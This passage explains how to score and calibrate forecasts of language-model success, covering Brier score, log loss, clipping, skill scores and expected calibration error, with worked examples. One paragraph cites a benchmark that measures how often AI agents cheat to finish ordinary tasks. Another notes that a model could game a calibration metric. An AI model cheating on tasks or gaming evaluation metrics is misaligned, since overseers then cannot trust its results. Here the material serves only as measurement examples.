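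The decomposition can also mislead when a predictor gives many different probabilities. If all 1,000 forecasts differ, each group holds one task, every group share is 0 or 1, and resolution takes its maximum value whatever the predictor knows. Graders usually group similar forecasts together, but this helps only if the groups are large. Dividing the 1,000 tasks at random into 100 groups of ten would produce an average resolution of about 0.0047, a third of B's resolution, even though random groups reflect no knowledge of the tasks. After similar forecasts are grouped, the three parts also no longer add up exactly to the Brier score of the original forecasts. Siegert's differences between scores always add up to that score, and they let the grader use a smooth correction curve instead of groups.

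*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split to every strictly proper rule. For log loss, the uncertainty equals A's score of 0.199. B and C both have a resolution of 0.076. C's reliability is 0.162, and D's is infinite.

### Near-certain forecasts

The Brier score and log loss differ most when the target model nearly always succeeds and forecasts should therefore be close to 1. If the true chance of success on a kind of task is 0.999 and a predictor forecasts 0.99, the predicted failure rate is ten times the true rate. The expected Brier loss is 0.00108, which is 8% above the minimum of 0.000999. The expected log loss is 0.0146, which is 85% above the minimum of 0.0079.

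| Forecast when the true chance is 0.999 | Expected Brier loss above its floor | Expected log loss above its floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 240% | 586% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 85% |
| 0.9999 | 0.08% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.1% | infinite |

The engineers may care a great deal about the difference. If they merge 10,000 patches unread, about 100 will be bad if the success chance is 0.99, and about ten if it is 0.999. But forecasting one of these probabilities when the other is true adds only 0.08 to the total Brier loss over 1,000 such tasks. A single task with a 50% chance of success adds 0.25 even when forecast perfectly, so in a test that mixes easy and hard tasks, the error on the easy ones barely affects the score.

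The Brier score also barely penalizes claiming certainty. If a predictor believes the probability of success is 0.999, forecasting 1 instead raises its expected loss by a tenth of a percent. Roitman points out that when a task fails, a forecast of 0.99 gets a loss of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss. A forecast of 0.999999 would get nearly the same Brier loss, but a log loss of 13.8.

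That sensitivity helps only if the labels are right. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that when some outcomes are mislabeled, noise dominates the log scores of forecasts near 0 or 1, and the rule stops rewarding honest forecasts. Suppose the target model always succeeds on some tasks, but the grader wrongly marks 1% of them as failures. A predictor that rightly forecasts 0.9999 then has an expected log loss of 0.092, compared with 0.056 for a predictor that forecasts 0.99. The better predictor scores 65% worse under log loss, but only 1% worse under the Brier score. Log loss is still proper here, but it rewards predicting the grader's label instead of the target model's success.

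### Clipping

A single failure at a forecast of 1 makes log loss infinite, so graders usually clip extreme forecasts. They choose a small number $\varepsilon$, raise any forecast below $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and lower any forecast above $1-\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$. The choice of $\varepsilon$ can decide a ranking. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, D's log loss is 0.240 and it beats C, which scores 0.284. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, D's log loss is 0.346 and it loses to C. Their ranking switches at about $\varepsilon=0.0037$.

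Clipping also adds information that a predictor's forecasts lacked. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, every forecast of 1 becomes 0.95, and D gets exactly A's score because the grader's choice of $\varepsilon$ supplied the success rate.

Some software uses a more harmful shortcut, leaving the forecast unchanged and only putting a floor $\varepsilon$ under the probability of what happened. A forecast of 1 then gets a loss of 0 after a success and at most $-\ln\varepsilon$ after a failure. With a floor of 0.001, a predictor whose estimate is 0.999 has an expected loss of 0.0079 if it reports that estimate and 0.0069 if it reports 1. Reporting 1 gives a lower expected loss than honest reporting for any estimate above about 0.997. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language model to forecast world events, notes that a log score with such a floor is no longer exactly proper. Clipping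 the forecast on both sides makes honest reporting optimal again, because a forecast of 1 then counts as 0.999 after a success too, although all forecasts beyond the clip get the same score.

A very low floor limits the temptation but still allows very large losses. *RCProb* uses $10^{-15}$, so a failure that was forecast as impossible has a loss of 34.5 nats. In a test of 1,000 tasks, one such failure would add 0.035 to the mean, which is more than a quarter of B's log loss. D's log loss would be 1.73 with this floor. *RCProb* therefore also reports the Brier score, which needs no clipping.

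Softening the logarithmic penalty for low probabilities can change more than the order of closely ranked models. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) has models forecast how a mathematical text continues, then measures whether the forecast raises the probability that a separate scoring model assigns to the true continuation. Its main score puts a floor of −2 under the log-likelihood of each token (a word or piece of a word), so all tokens with a probability below about 0.14 count the same. Without the floor, forecasts from the small model GPT-5.4 nano make the true text less likely than ordinary context of the same length does. The paper attributes this to weak forecasts occasionally making the scoring model confident about a wrong token, with a few of these tokens dominating the average.

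A grader who uses log loss should therefore fix the clip value before seeing any forecasts and publish it with the score. Even better, the grader can tell predictors in advance that forecasts must lie between, say, 0.001 and 0.999, so that they decide how close to certainty to go. Recomputing the ranking with two or three other clip values is quick and shows whether the ranking depends on the clip value.

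### The case for each rule

Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, wrote that there was little guidance on which strictly proper rule to use, and practice still varies. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and a logarithmic score, respectively.

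The argument for log loss is strongest when small probabilities of failure matter, because it distinguishes a 1% chance of failure from a 0.1% chance, which the Brier score barely does. Log loss also directly measures how strongly the outcomes favor one predictor over another. The product of the probabilities a predictor gave to all 1,000 outcomes is the probability it assigned to the whole record, and the difference between two predictors' total log losses is the logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities. The record was about $e^{76}$ times as probable under B's forecasts as under A's.

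*In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) shows that the logarithmic rule is the only proper scoring rule that is local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. This is a reason to prefer it for forecasts over many possible answers, but not for success-or-failure outcomes. There, the probability of one result fixes the probability of the other, so every rule is local.

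The Brier score is safer when the labels may be wrong or the test is small, because no single task can score worse than 1. It can also distinguish between predictors with infinite log loss. A predictor that forecast 999 tasks perfectly and gave a probability of 1 to one task that failed would have an infinite log loss, the same as D's, but a Brier score of 0.001. However, the Brier score is less sensitive to differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues also complain that it puts too much weight on questions with a high base rate. Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference in terms of decisions, with the Brier score giving equal weight to every ratio of severity between the two kinds of mistake and log loss giving extra weight to very lopsided ratios.

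Reporting both scores takes almost no extra work, and it is reassuring when they agree. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) predicts whether a language model will name a given brand. Before each of four test rounds, it required its main predictor to score strictly lower than three simple baselines, one of them a constant forecast, on both the Brier score and log loss. The predictor did so in all four rounds. In the 1,000-task test, only B scores lower than A on both. When the two rules disagree, as they do over C and D, it helps to check the few failures to which a predictor had given a probability near zero. If a second check confirms the labels on those tasks, the log loss deserves more weight.

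## Correcting scores for a high success rate

Predictor A doesn't distinguish between tasks, but its Brier score of 0.0475 is close to a perfect 0 because the target model rarely fails. If a predictor forecasts the success rate $q$ for every task, the reliability and resolution terms of Murphy's decomposition are both zero, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, $q(1-q)$. Its log loss equals the entropy of the success rate. Both scores approach zero as $q$ approaches 0 or 1.

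| Success rate | Brier score of a constant forecast | Log loss of a constant forecast (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |

A low raw score may therefore reflect the target model's success rate rather than the predictor's skill. A predictor that scores 0.10 on a target model with a 50% success rate has a loss 60% lower than the constant forecast's, while one that scores 0.0099 on a target model with a 99% success rate does no better than the constant forecast.

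Many current models succeed often enough for this to matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, so constant forecasts for them would have Brier scores between 0.020 and 0.038. The paper also measured how often models succeed consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure, and a constant forecast at that rate would score 0.122. For the same models and questions, the stricter definition of success makes the constant forecast's score three to six times as high.

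Forecasts of misbehavior have the same problem when the misbehavior is rare. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A forecaster who knew only these rates, and predicted each model's rate for every run, would have Brier scores of about 0.008, 0.151 and 0.234. The forecaster's score would be 29 times better for GPT-6.2 Astra than for Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though the forecaster could not tell which runs of either model involved cheating.

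### Skill scores

A skill score measures how much of a reference forecast's loss a predictor removes:

$$\text{skill score}=1-\frac{\text{predictor's loss}}{\text{reference forecast's loss}}$$

The skill score is 0 for a predictor that does as well as the reference, 1 for a perfect predictor and negative for one that does worse. It is called the Brier skill score when the fraction uses Brier scores, but the same formula works with log loss. Predictor A gave its forecast of 0.95 before the test, so it can serve as the reference for the other three.

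| Predictor | Brier score | Brier skill score | Log-loss skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.0339 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.0670 | −0.41 | −0.43 |
| D | 0.0500 | −0.05 | minus infinity |

The raw Brier scores are all within 0.034 of each other, but the skill scores clearly separate B from the rest. B's skill is higher under log loss than under the Brier score because log loss gives more credit for raising the forecast from 0.95 to 0.989 on the 900 tasks B didn't flag. Those tasks account for 27% of B's improvement over A under log loss and 10% under the Brier score.

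When the reference equals the test's success rate, the Brier skill score is the difference between resolution and reliability (the miscalibration term), divided by uncertainty. C's score is therefore −0.41, which is 0.29 for resolution minus 0.70 for miscalibration. If the grader clips forecasts at 0.99, D's log-loss skill is −0.21 instead of minus infinity.

A score called a "Brier skill score" may not correct for the success rate. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had agents forecast 330 world events from early 2026 by assigning probabilities to answers the agents came up with themselves. Their "Brier skill score" is 1 minus the sum of squared errors over those answers and the correct one. An agent gets 1 for certainty in the correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for certainty in a wrong one. Zero is a meaningful threshold in that setting, and several leading models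 scored below it. But the reference loss is 1 on every question, however easy. If a grader applied this formula to success and failure on the 1,000 coding tasks, A would score 0.905 and B 0.932. A reader who expected zero to mean "no better than the success rate" would conclude that A was an excellent predictor.

### Choosing the reference

Suppose half of a test's tasks come from a benchmark on which the target model succeeds 99% of the time and half from one on which it succeeds 60% of the time. The overall success rate is 79.5%, and a constant forecast at that rate has a Brier score of 0.163. A predictor that forecasts each benchmark's own rate scores 0.125, so its skill is 0.23, even though it cannot distinguish between tasks from the same benchmark. If the grader uses the benchmark rates as the reference, the predictor's skill is zero.

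A test with several benchmarks therefore needs at least a separate rate for each. It could also use separate rates for topics within a benchmark, though these may make little difference when failures are rare. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Suppose that half the questions were visual and that the 73% figure also held for a model that answers 97% correctly. The model would fail on 4.4% of visual questions and 1.6% of the others. Forecasting the success rate for each group would lower the Brier score by less than 1% and the log loss by about 2.5%, compared with forecasting 97% for every question. The model would still answer most visual questions correctly, so the topic alone is a weak guide to which ones it will fail.

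A grader can also use a simple model of difficulty as the reference. Suppose B flagged its 100 tasks because their bug reports were short. A rule that gives 0.60 to tasks with short reports and 0.989 to the others would make the same forecasts, so B's skill relative to that rule would be zero. B's warnings would still help the engineers, but no more than a word count would. This kind of reference is most informative when the predictor is expensive to run or its developers say it understands the tasks.

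*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast world events, uses a much more demanding reference. It compares each agent's forecast with the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the same event, at the deadline for submitting forecasts. An agent that copies the market price scores zero, and an agent can beat the market only by knowing something its traders have missed or weighed badly. Similarly, a grader could compare a new predictor of language model behavior with the best existing one on each task.

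Whatever its form, the reference should come from data collected before the test. The predictor couldn't know the test's success rate in advance, so a reference that uses it has an unfair advantage. The advantage is tiny for one overall rate on 1,000 tasks, but it grows when the grader calculates many rates from small groups. If the true success rate in a group of $n$ independent tasks is $q$, forecasting the rate observed in that same group has an expected Brier score of

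$$q(1-q)\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Some of the 20 categories in *Humanity's First Exam* contain only eight questions. With groups of that size, setting the reference from the observed outcomes would cut its expected loss by an eighth even if the categories didn't differ.

Old data can cause the opposite problem. A constant forecast of $r$ on a test with success rate $q$ has a Brier score of $q(1-q)+(r-q)^2$, so a reference forecast far from $q$ makes every predictor look better. If the grader took the rate from an older version of the coding agent that succeeded on 80% of tasks, the reference would score 0.070. B's skill would rise from 0.29 to 0.52, and C's would rise from −0.41 to 0.04, so C would appear slightly useful.

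The earlier tasks also need to resemble the test. Each group of four questions in *Humanity's First Exam* started from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in four tries. A model's success rate on ordinary easy questions would probably be too high a reference for this test, and an older model's success rate might be too low.

When good earlier data are scarce, a grader can report a second skill score that uses the test's own success rate as the baseline. No constant forecast could have done better on that test, so a predictor with a positive score has beaten every constant forecast the grader could have chosen.

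### Winkler's score

Pacchiardi and colleagues had to compare predictors for 41 language models with very different accuracies. Because the Brier score of a constant forecast differs between models, they also used a score that Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. It gives 0 to a constant forecast at the model's average accuracy $c$ and 1 to a perfect predictor, but it makes the correction separately for each task. With $s$ as the forecast and $y$ as the outcome, the score for one task is

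$$W=\frac{(c-y)^2-(s-y)^2}{\beta},\qquad \beta=\begin{cases}c^2 & \text{if } s\le c\\ (1-c)^2 & \text{if } s>c\end{cases}$$

The numerator is how much the forecast $s$ improves on the squared error of $c$. The denominator is the largest improvement possible for a forecast on the same side of $c$. A forecast above $c$ improves most when it is 1 and the task succeeds, and a forecast below $c$ improves most when it is 0 and the task fails. In either case, the forecast earns one point. A predictor's final score is its average over all tasks.

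For the test of 1,000 tasks, $c$ is 0.95. The denominator is 0.9025 for forecasts up to 0.95 and 0.0025 for higher ones, so the same difference in squared error counts 361 times as much above 0.95 as below it.

| B's forecast | Outcome | Tasks | Points per task | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | success | 60 | −0.17 | −10.5 |
| 0.60 | failure | 40 | 0.60 | 24.0 |
| 0.989 | success | 890 | 0.95 | 846.9 |
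| 0.989 | failure | 10 | −30.2 | −302.5 |

B's total of 558 points gives it a score of 0.56, nearly twice its Brier skill score. Only 14 of those points come from the 100 flagged tasks, which include 40 of the 50 failures. B gets nearly all its points by forecasting slightly higher chances of success than A on tasks that usually succeed. When a task fails at a forecast of 0.989, B loses about 30 points and needs 32 successes at the same forecast to make up for them.

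The expected score of an honest, well-informed predictor explains this weighting. If it believes that the chance of success is $p$ and reports $p$, it expects

$$\left(\frac{p-c}{1-c}\right)^2 \text{ if } p>c, \qquad \left(\frac{c-p}{c}\right)^2 \text{ if } p\le c$$

The score is therefore the square of the fraction of the distance from $c$ to certainty that the forecast covers. A forecast that moves from 0.95 to 0.989 covers 78% of the distance to 1 and scores about 0.61. A forecast that moves from 0.95 to 0.60 covers only 37% of the distance to 0 and scores about 0.14, even though it is the one the engineers can use to decide which patches to read.

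The Winkler score ranks C (−0.02) above D (−1.00), the reverse of their order under the Brier skill score. All of C's forecasts are below 0.95, where the Winkler score penalizes errors lightly. D forecasts certain success on every task and loses 39 points for each failure. This penalty is sensible if users care about the difference between a 95% and a 99.9% chance of success. But the score is a poor guide for users who want help finding failures, because the safe tasks dominate it.

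Pacchiardi and colleagues tested models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and found high Winkler scores only for predictors of fairly accurate models. For models with low accuracy, no predictor scored above zero. Predictors that used richer representations of the question's text did worse on these models than predictors that used only single words from it, and the researchers suggest that the richer representations led to overfitting. For accurate models, the richer representations worked better.

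Winkler's weighting may also contribute to the low scores. If a model answers only 10% of questions correctly, the small denominator applies to forecasts below 0.10. A forecast of 0.05 then loses more than nine points if the model answers correctly, and a weak model will get some multiple-choice questions right by luck. Brier skill scores for the same predictors would show how much of the result depends on this weighting.

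### Incentives to misreport

The Brier score is strictly proper, but the Brier skill score is not. Gneiting and Raftery made this point about skill scores in general. The reason is that the reference's loss depends on the outcomes, so the same improvement counts for more on some tests than on others.

The problem is most extreme in a test of two tasks. Suppose a predictor estimates that each task has a 95% chance of success, and the grader uses the test's own success rate as the reference. If both tasks succeed or both fail, the reference has zero loss and the skill score is undefined. If the grader leaves out such tests, only those with one success and one failure remain. The predictor then gets its best expected score by forecasting 0.50 for both tasks. This would be true of any estimate that was the same for both tasks.

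In larger tests the distortion is smaller and goes the other way. A predictor can improve its expected score by forecasting too high, because tests that happen to contain few failures have a small reference loss, which makes errors on them count for more. If a predictor believes that each of 100 independent tasks has a 95% chance of success and gives them all the same forecast, its best forecast is about 0.960. With 1,000 tasks, it is 0.951. Murphy proved in 1973 that the incentive to misreport disappears as the number of tasks grows.

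A reference forecast taken from earlier data solves only part of the problem, because its loss on the test still varies with the number of failures. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the agent's Brier score from the market's instead of using a ratio. If the market price implies a 60% chance, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the agent's score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. The agent's forecast can't affect the market's loss, so honest reporting is still the only way to maximize its expected score.

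But differences are hard to compare between target models. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 resolved questions are enough to detect an average improvement of 0.02 over the market with 80% power. No predictor could improve on a constant forecast by that much when the target model succeeds 99% of the time, because the constant forecast's loss is only 0.0099.

A grader can keep both properties by dividing the difference by a number fixed in advance, such as $r(1-r)$ for an earlier success rate of $r$. In the test of 1,000 tasks, the earlier and observed rates are both 0.95, so B still scores 0.29. Winkler's score is also strictly proper if the grader fixes $c$ before the test, but it may not be if the grader calculates $c$ from the outcomes.

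### When failures are few

Skill scores also become unstable when the reference forecast has a loss close to zero. Suppose a predictor gives each of 100 tasks a 0.98 chance of success, and the reference forecast is 0.99. If every task succeeds, the predictor's skill score is −3, because its loss is four times the reference's. If one task fails, the score is −0.01, and if two fail, it is slightly above zero. When the true success rate is 99%, a test of this size has no failures about 37% of the time and exactly one failure another 37% of the time, so a single task can determine whether the score is −3 or −0.01.

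With 1,000 tasks and 50 failures, B's Brier skill score of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.05. With 100 tasks and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 0.16, and the grader could hardly tell B's skill from zero. A grader with several small tests should add up the losses from all of them and compute one skill score from the totals, because averaging the separate skill scores would let one test with no failures dominate the result.

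Winkler's score is even more sensitive. If 18 more of B's 900 unflagged tasks had failed, its Winkler score would have fallen from 0.56 to just below zero, while its Brier skill score relative to a fixed forecast of 0.95 would have been 0.19. A grader who wrongly marks one good patch as a failure can therefore lower B's score by 31 points.

Even a large benchmark may contain very few failures or instances of misbehavior. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had four variants, the 25 scenarios would yield 500 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% would mean that it cheated in four of them. Those four might be repeats of the same variant. A skill score for predicting when this model cheats would depend almost entirely on the forecasts for those four runs.

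### Equal skill and unequal usefulness

Two predictors with the same skill score can differ greatly in how useful they are. Suppose one predicts the results of a model that succeeds on 99% of 1,000 coding tasks, and the other predicts the results of a model that succeeds on 60%. Each predictor flags as many tasks as its target model fails, and assigns the correct probability of success to each group, flagged and unflagged. Both have a Brier skill score of about 0.25.

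| | Success rate 99% | Success rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged | 10 | 400 |
| Failures among flagged tasks | 5 of 10 | 279 of 400 |
| Failures among the other tasks | 5 of 990 | 121 of 600 |
| Failures found by reading as many tasks at random | 0.1 | 160 |

At 99% success, the engineers can read ten patches, find half of the bad ones and merge the rest with a failure rate of 0.5%. At 60%, they have to read 400 patches, and one in five of the others is still bad, so they probably can't merge those unread. But with the second predictor, they find 119 more bad patches than they would by reading at random, compared with about five more with the first. If each bad patch costs the same to find later, the second predictor saves far more money. If a single bad patch could cause a disaster, even the five left at 99% may be too many.

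The same skill can also leave more or less room for improvement, depending on the noise floor. For Olmo-3 on the 500 mathematics problems, the floor was about 40% of the constant forecast's score, so no predictor could expect a skill above about 0.60 before the model answered. If B's two probabilities are the true chances for every task in their groups, no predictor could expect a skill above B's 0.29 from the tasks alone.

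## Checking calibration

Predictor C scores worse than a constant forecast only because its probabilities are too low. A grader can find this kind of error by comparing forecasts with observed frequencies.

The grader first groups tasks with similar forecasts into bins. Many papers use ten bins of equal width, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. For each bin, the grader computes the mean forecast and the share of tasks that succeeded, then plots the share against the mean forecast in a reliability diagram. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

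Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the tasks:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\bar s_k-o_k\right|$$

Here $\bar s_k$ is the mean forecast in bin $k$, $o_k$ is the observed success rate, and the bin holds $n_k$ of the $N$ tasks.

| Predictor | Points in the diagram (forecast, observed) | ECE | Mean forecast minus success rate |
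|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.95, 0.95) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0.60, 0.60) and (0.989, 0.989) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.50, 0.60) and (0.80, 0.989) | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| D | (1.00, 0.95) | 0.05 | +0.05 |

C's ECE, for example, is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.189, or 0.18.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger error. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. After they excluded 13 that were already solved or badly posed, the model settled 9 of the other 87.

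| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The expected calibration error is 0.513. The exclusions make little difference, since counting all 100 conjectures gives 0.494. But the model chose the conjectures itself, which probably made its overconfidence look worse, because keeping only problems with high forecasts favors those whose chances it overestimated.

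### Perfect calibration without information

A and D don't distinguish between tasks, yet A has the same perfect ECE as B, and D has a better ECE than C. A grader therefore can't use ECE to rank predictors by usefulness.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked at public reports for recent releases from nine model families and found that none reported calibration. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score. They also point out that a predictor can push its ECE toward zero by forecasting the overall accuracy every time, so a model could do very well this way if the calibration score were ECE alone.

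ECE can improve while a model gets worse. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) told nine models to reason without phrases that tended to accompany high confidence. For one Llama model, ECE on multiple-choice questions improved from 0.245 to 0.079, but accuracy fell from 62% to 25%, about what guessing would achieve, and the Brier score got worse by a quarter.

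Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, had 13 models write two solutions to each problem, choose the better one and state their confidence. JiuZhang3.0-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but its choices agreed with a panel of three language-model judges only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

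### How the choice of bins changes the result

ECE can also mislead as a measure of calibration. Suppose two more predictors forecast the same 1,000 coding tasks. E gives 500 tasks a 0.92 chance of success, and the model succeeds on 490 of them. E gives the other 500 a 0.98 chance, and the model succeeds on 460. E's forecasts are 6 points off for both groups, and it gives the harder tasks the higher forecasts. F gives every task 0.97, which is 2 points above the overall success rate of 95%.

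| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| ECE with ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0.02 |
| ECE with twenty equal-width bins | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | 0.0502 | 0.0479 |

With ten bins, all of E's forecasts fall in the top one. Their mean is 0.95, which matches the success rate, so the errors cancel and E looks perfectly calibrated. With twenty bins, the boundary at 0.95 separates the two groups, and F looks better calibrated than E. This problem is worst for target models that usually succeed, because most sensible forecasts for them are above 0.9.

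In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning can understate the true calibration error but never overstate it. This is because positive and negative gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies can cancel when averaged within a bin. For an image classifier, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

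Calibration is harder to check for language models because they favor a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three favorite numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on only 79% of those. When so many forecasts share a value, moving one bin boundary can change the result a lot. For the same GPT-5.2 answers on a multiple-choice test, ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that held equal numbers of answers. A scale from 0 to 20 lowered ECE for all six models and made it less sensitive to the type of bin.

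Finer bins don't reveal errors that cancel between different kinds of task. If a predictor gives 0.95 to every task, and the target model succeeds on 99% of the Python tasks and 91% of an equal number of Java tasks, the ECE is zero however narrow the bins are. Woo and colleagues therefore measure calibration separately for each category of question.

### Small samples

ECE adds up absolute gaps, so a chance error in one bin can't offset a chance error in another. If a bin holds $n$ tasks with a true success rate of $p$, a perfectly calibrated predictor still has an expected gap of about

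$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

With more bins, each bin contains fewer tasks and the expected calibration error (ECE) is larger. The table shows the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated predictor whose forecasts are all close to 0.95.

| Tasks in the test | One bin | Ten bins of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.0055 | 0.017 |

On 100 tasks with ten bins, this perfect predictor would on average look worse than D, whose expected ECE is 0.05.

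*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which this upward bias is largest for well-calibrated predictors. When forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably detecting a calibration error of 2 points took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable. Fewer tasks are enough when the forecasts are close to 1 and fall in a single bin. For example, F's 2-point error on 1,000 tasks is nearly four standard errors.

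An ECE above zero is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. A safer test is to draw artificial outcomes from the predictor's forecasts, compute their ECE, and repeat this a thousand times. A real ECE higher than 95% of the artificial ones is unlikely to be due to chance.

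### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to use bins that hold equal numbers of tasks. Roelofs and colleagues found that this reduced the bias of every bin-based method they tried. But 42% of GPT-5.2's answers were "95", and ten equal bins would have to split those identical forecasts arbitrarily. When forecasts repeat this often, it is better to use one bin for each distinct forecast, provided each bin holds enough tasks.

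The number of bins should also depend on the number of tasks in the test. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias disappears only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of tasks, and mentions a proposal to make it proportional to the cube root of the number of tasks. With a constant of one, this gives ten bins for 1,000 tasks and about five for 100.

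Another repair is to subtract the expected noise. If the grader squares the gaps instead of taking absolute values, this means subtracting $o_k(1-o_k)/(n_k-1)$ from each bin's squared gap. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) notes that this gives the same result as a correction meteorologists had already made to the reliability term of the Brier score. The corrected estimate can be negative (A's would be −0.00005), and Roelofs and colleagues found that it varied more from sample to sample than their own method. The correction also misses errors that cancel within a bin.

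Their method, called the sweep, keeps adding equal-count bins as long as the success rate rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration measurements. The sweep assumes that higher forecasts go with higher success rates, which is false for E. With two bins, E's success rate falls from 98% to 92%, so the sweep goes back to one bin and gives an error of zero.

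Smooth versions of ECE avoid bin boundaries by comparing each forecast with a weighted average of outcomes at nearby forecasts. The grader must choose how wide a range of forecasts to average over. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one such kernel method had the least bias for perfectly calibrated predictors but by far the most bias for realistic ones.

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing curve that best predicts outcomes from forecasts in squared error, without bins or a smoothing width. The reliability term is how much the Brier score improves when the curve's values replace the forecasts, and it is again 0.0331 for C. For E, the curve is flat at 0.95 and the reliability term is 0.0027, so this method does detect E's error, though it understates the true value of 0.0036. Its drawbacks are that the curve also fits some noise in a small test and that squared units are harder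 to interpret than percentage points.

### Average overconfidence

The mean forecast minus the success rate is much simpler than ECE, and a grader can estimate it reliably from fewer tasks. It can't show whether a predictor is calibrated at each forecast level. For E the difference is zero, even though E is miscalibrated at individual levels. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of this difference, and the two are equal when the forecasts in every bin err in the same direction, as with C, D and the geometry conjectures.

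*Blind Spots* (2026) reports this average for agents that forecast their success on command-line tasks from each task's description alone. Forecasts were too high by 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their forecasts by less than their success rates fell, so the errors grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

An average can hide opposite errors on different kinds of question. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them about facts the models could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on questions about spatial reasoning and the wording of books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. The study describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated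 because it had the lowest Brier score, but that score also rewards discrimination, and the model was underconfident in all four categories of question.

### Recalibration

If a predictor is consistently too high or too low, a grader can learn a correction from earlier tasks and apply it to new ones. The three usual methods differ in how flexible the correction is. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every forecast, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, by the same number. Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. Isotonic regression allows any curve from original to corrected forecasts that never falls.

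Suppose the engineers have C's forecasts for 1,000 earlier tasks, with the same success rates as in the test.

| Correction | C's 0.50 becomes | C's 0.80 becomes | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.0670 | 0.18 |
| Temperature | 0.50 | 0.989 | 0.0349 | 0.01 |
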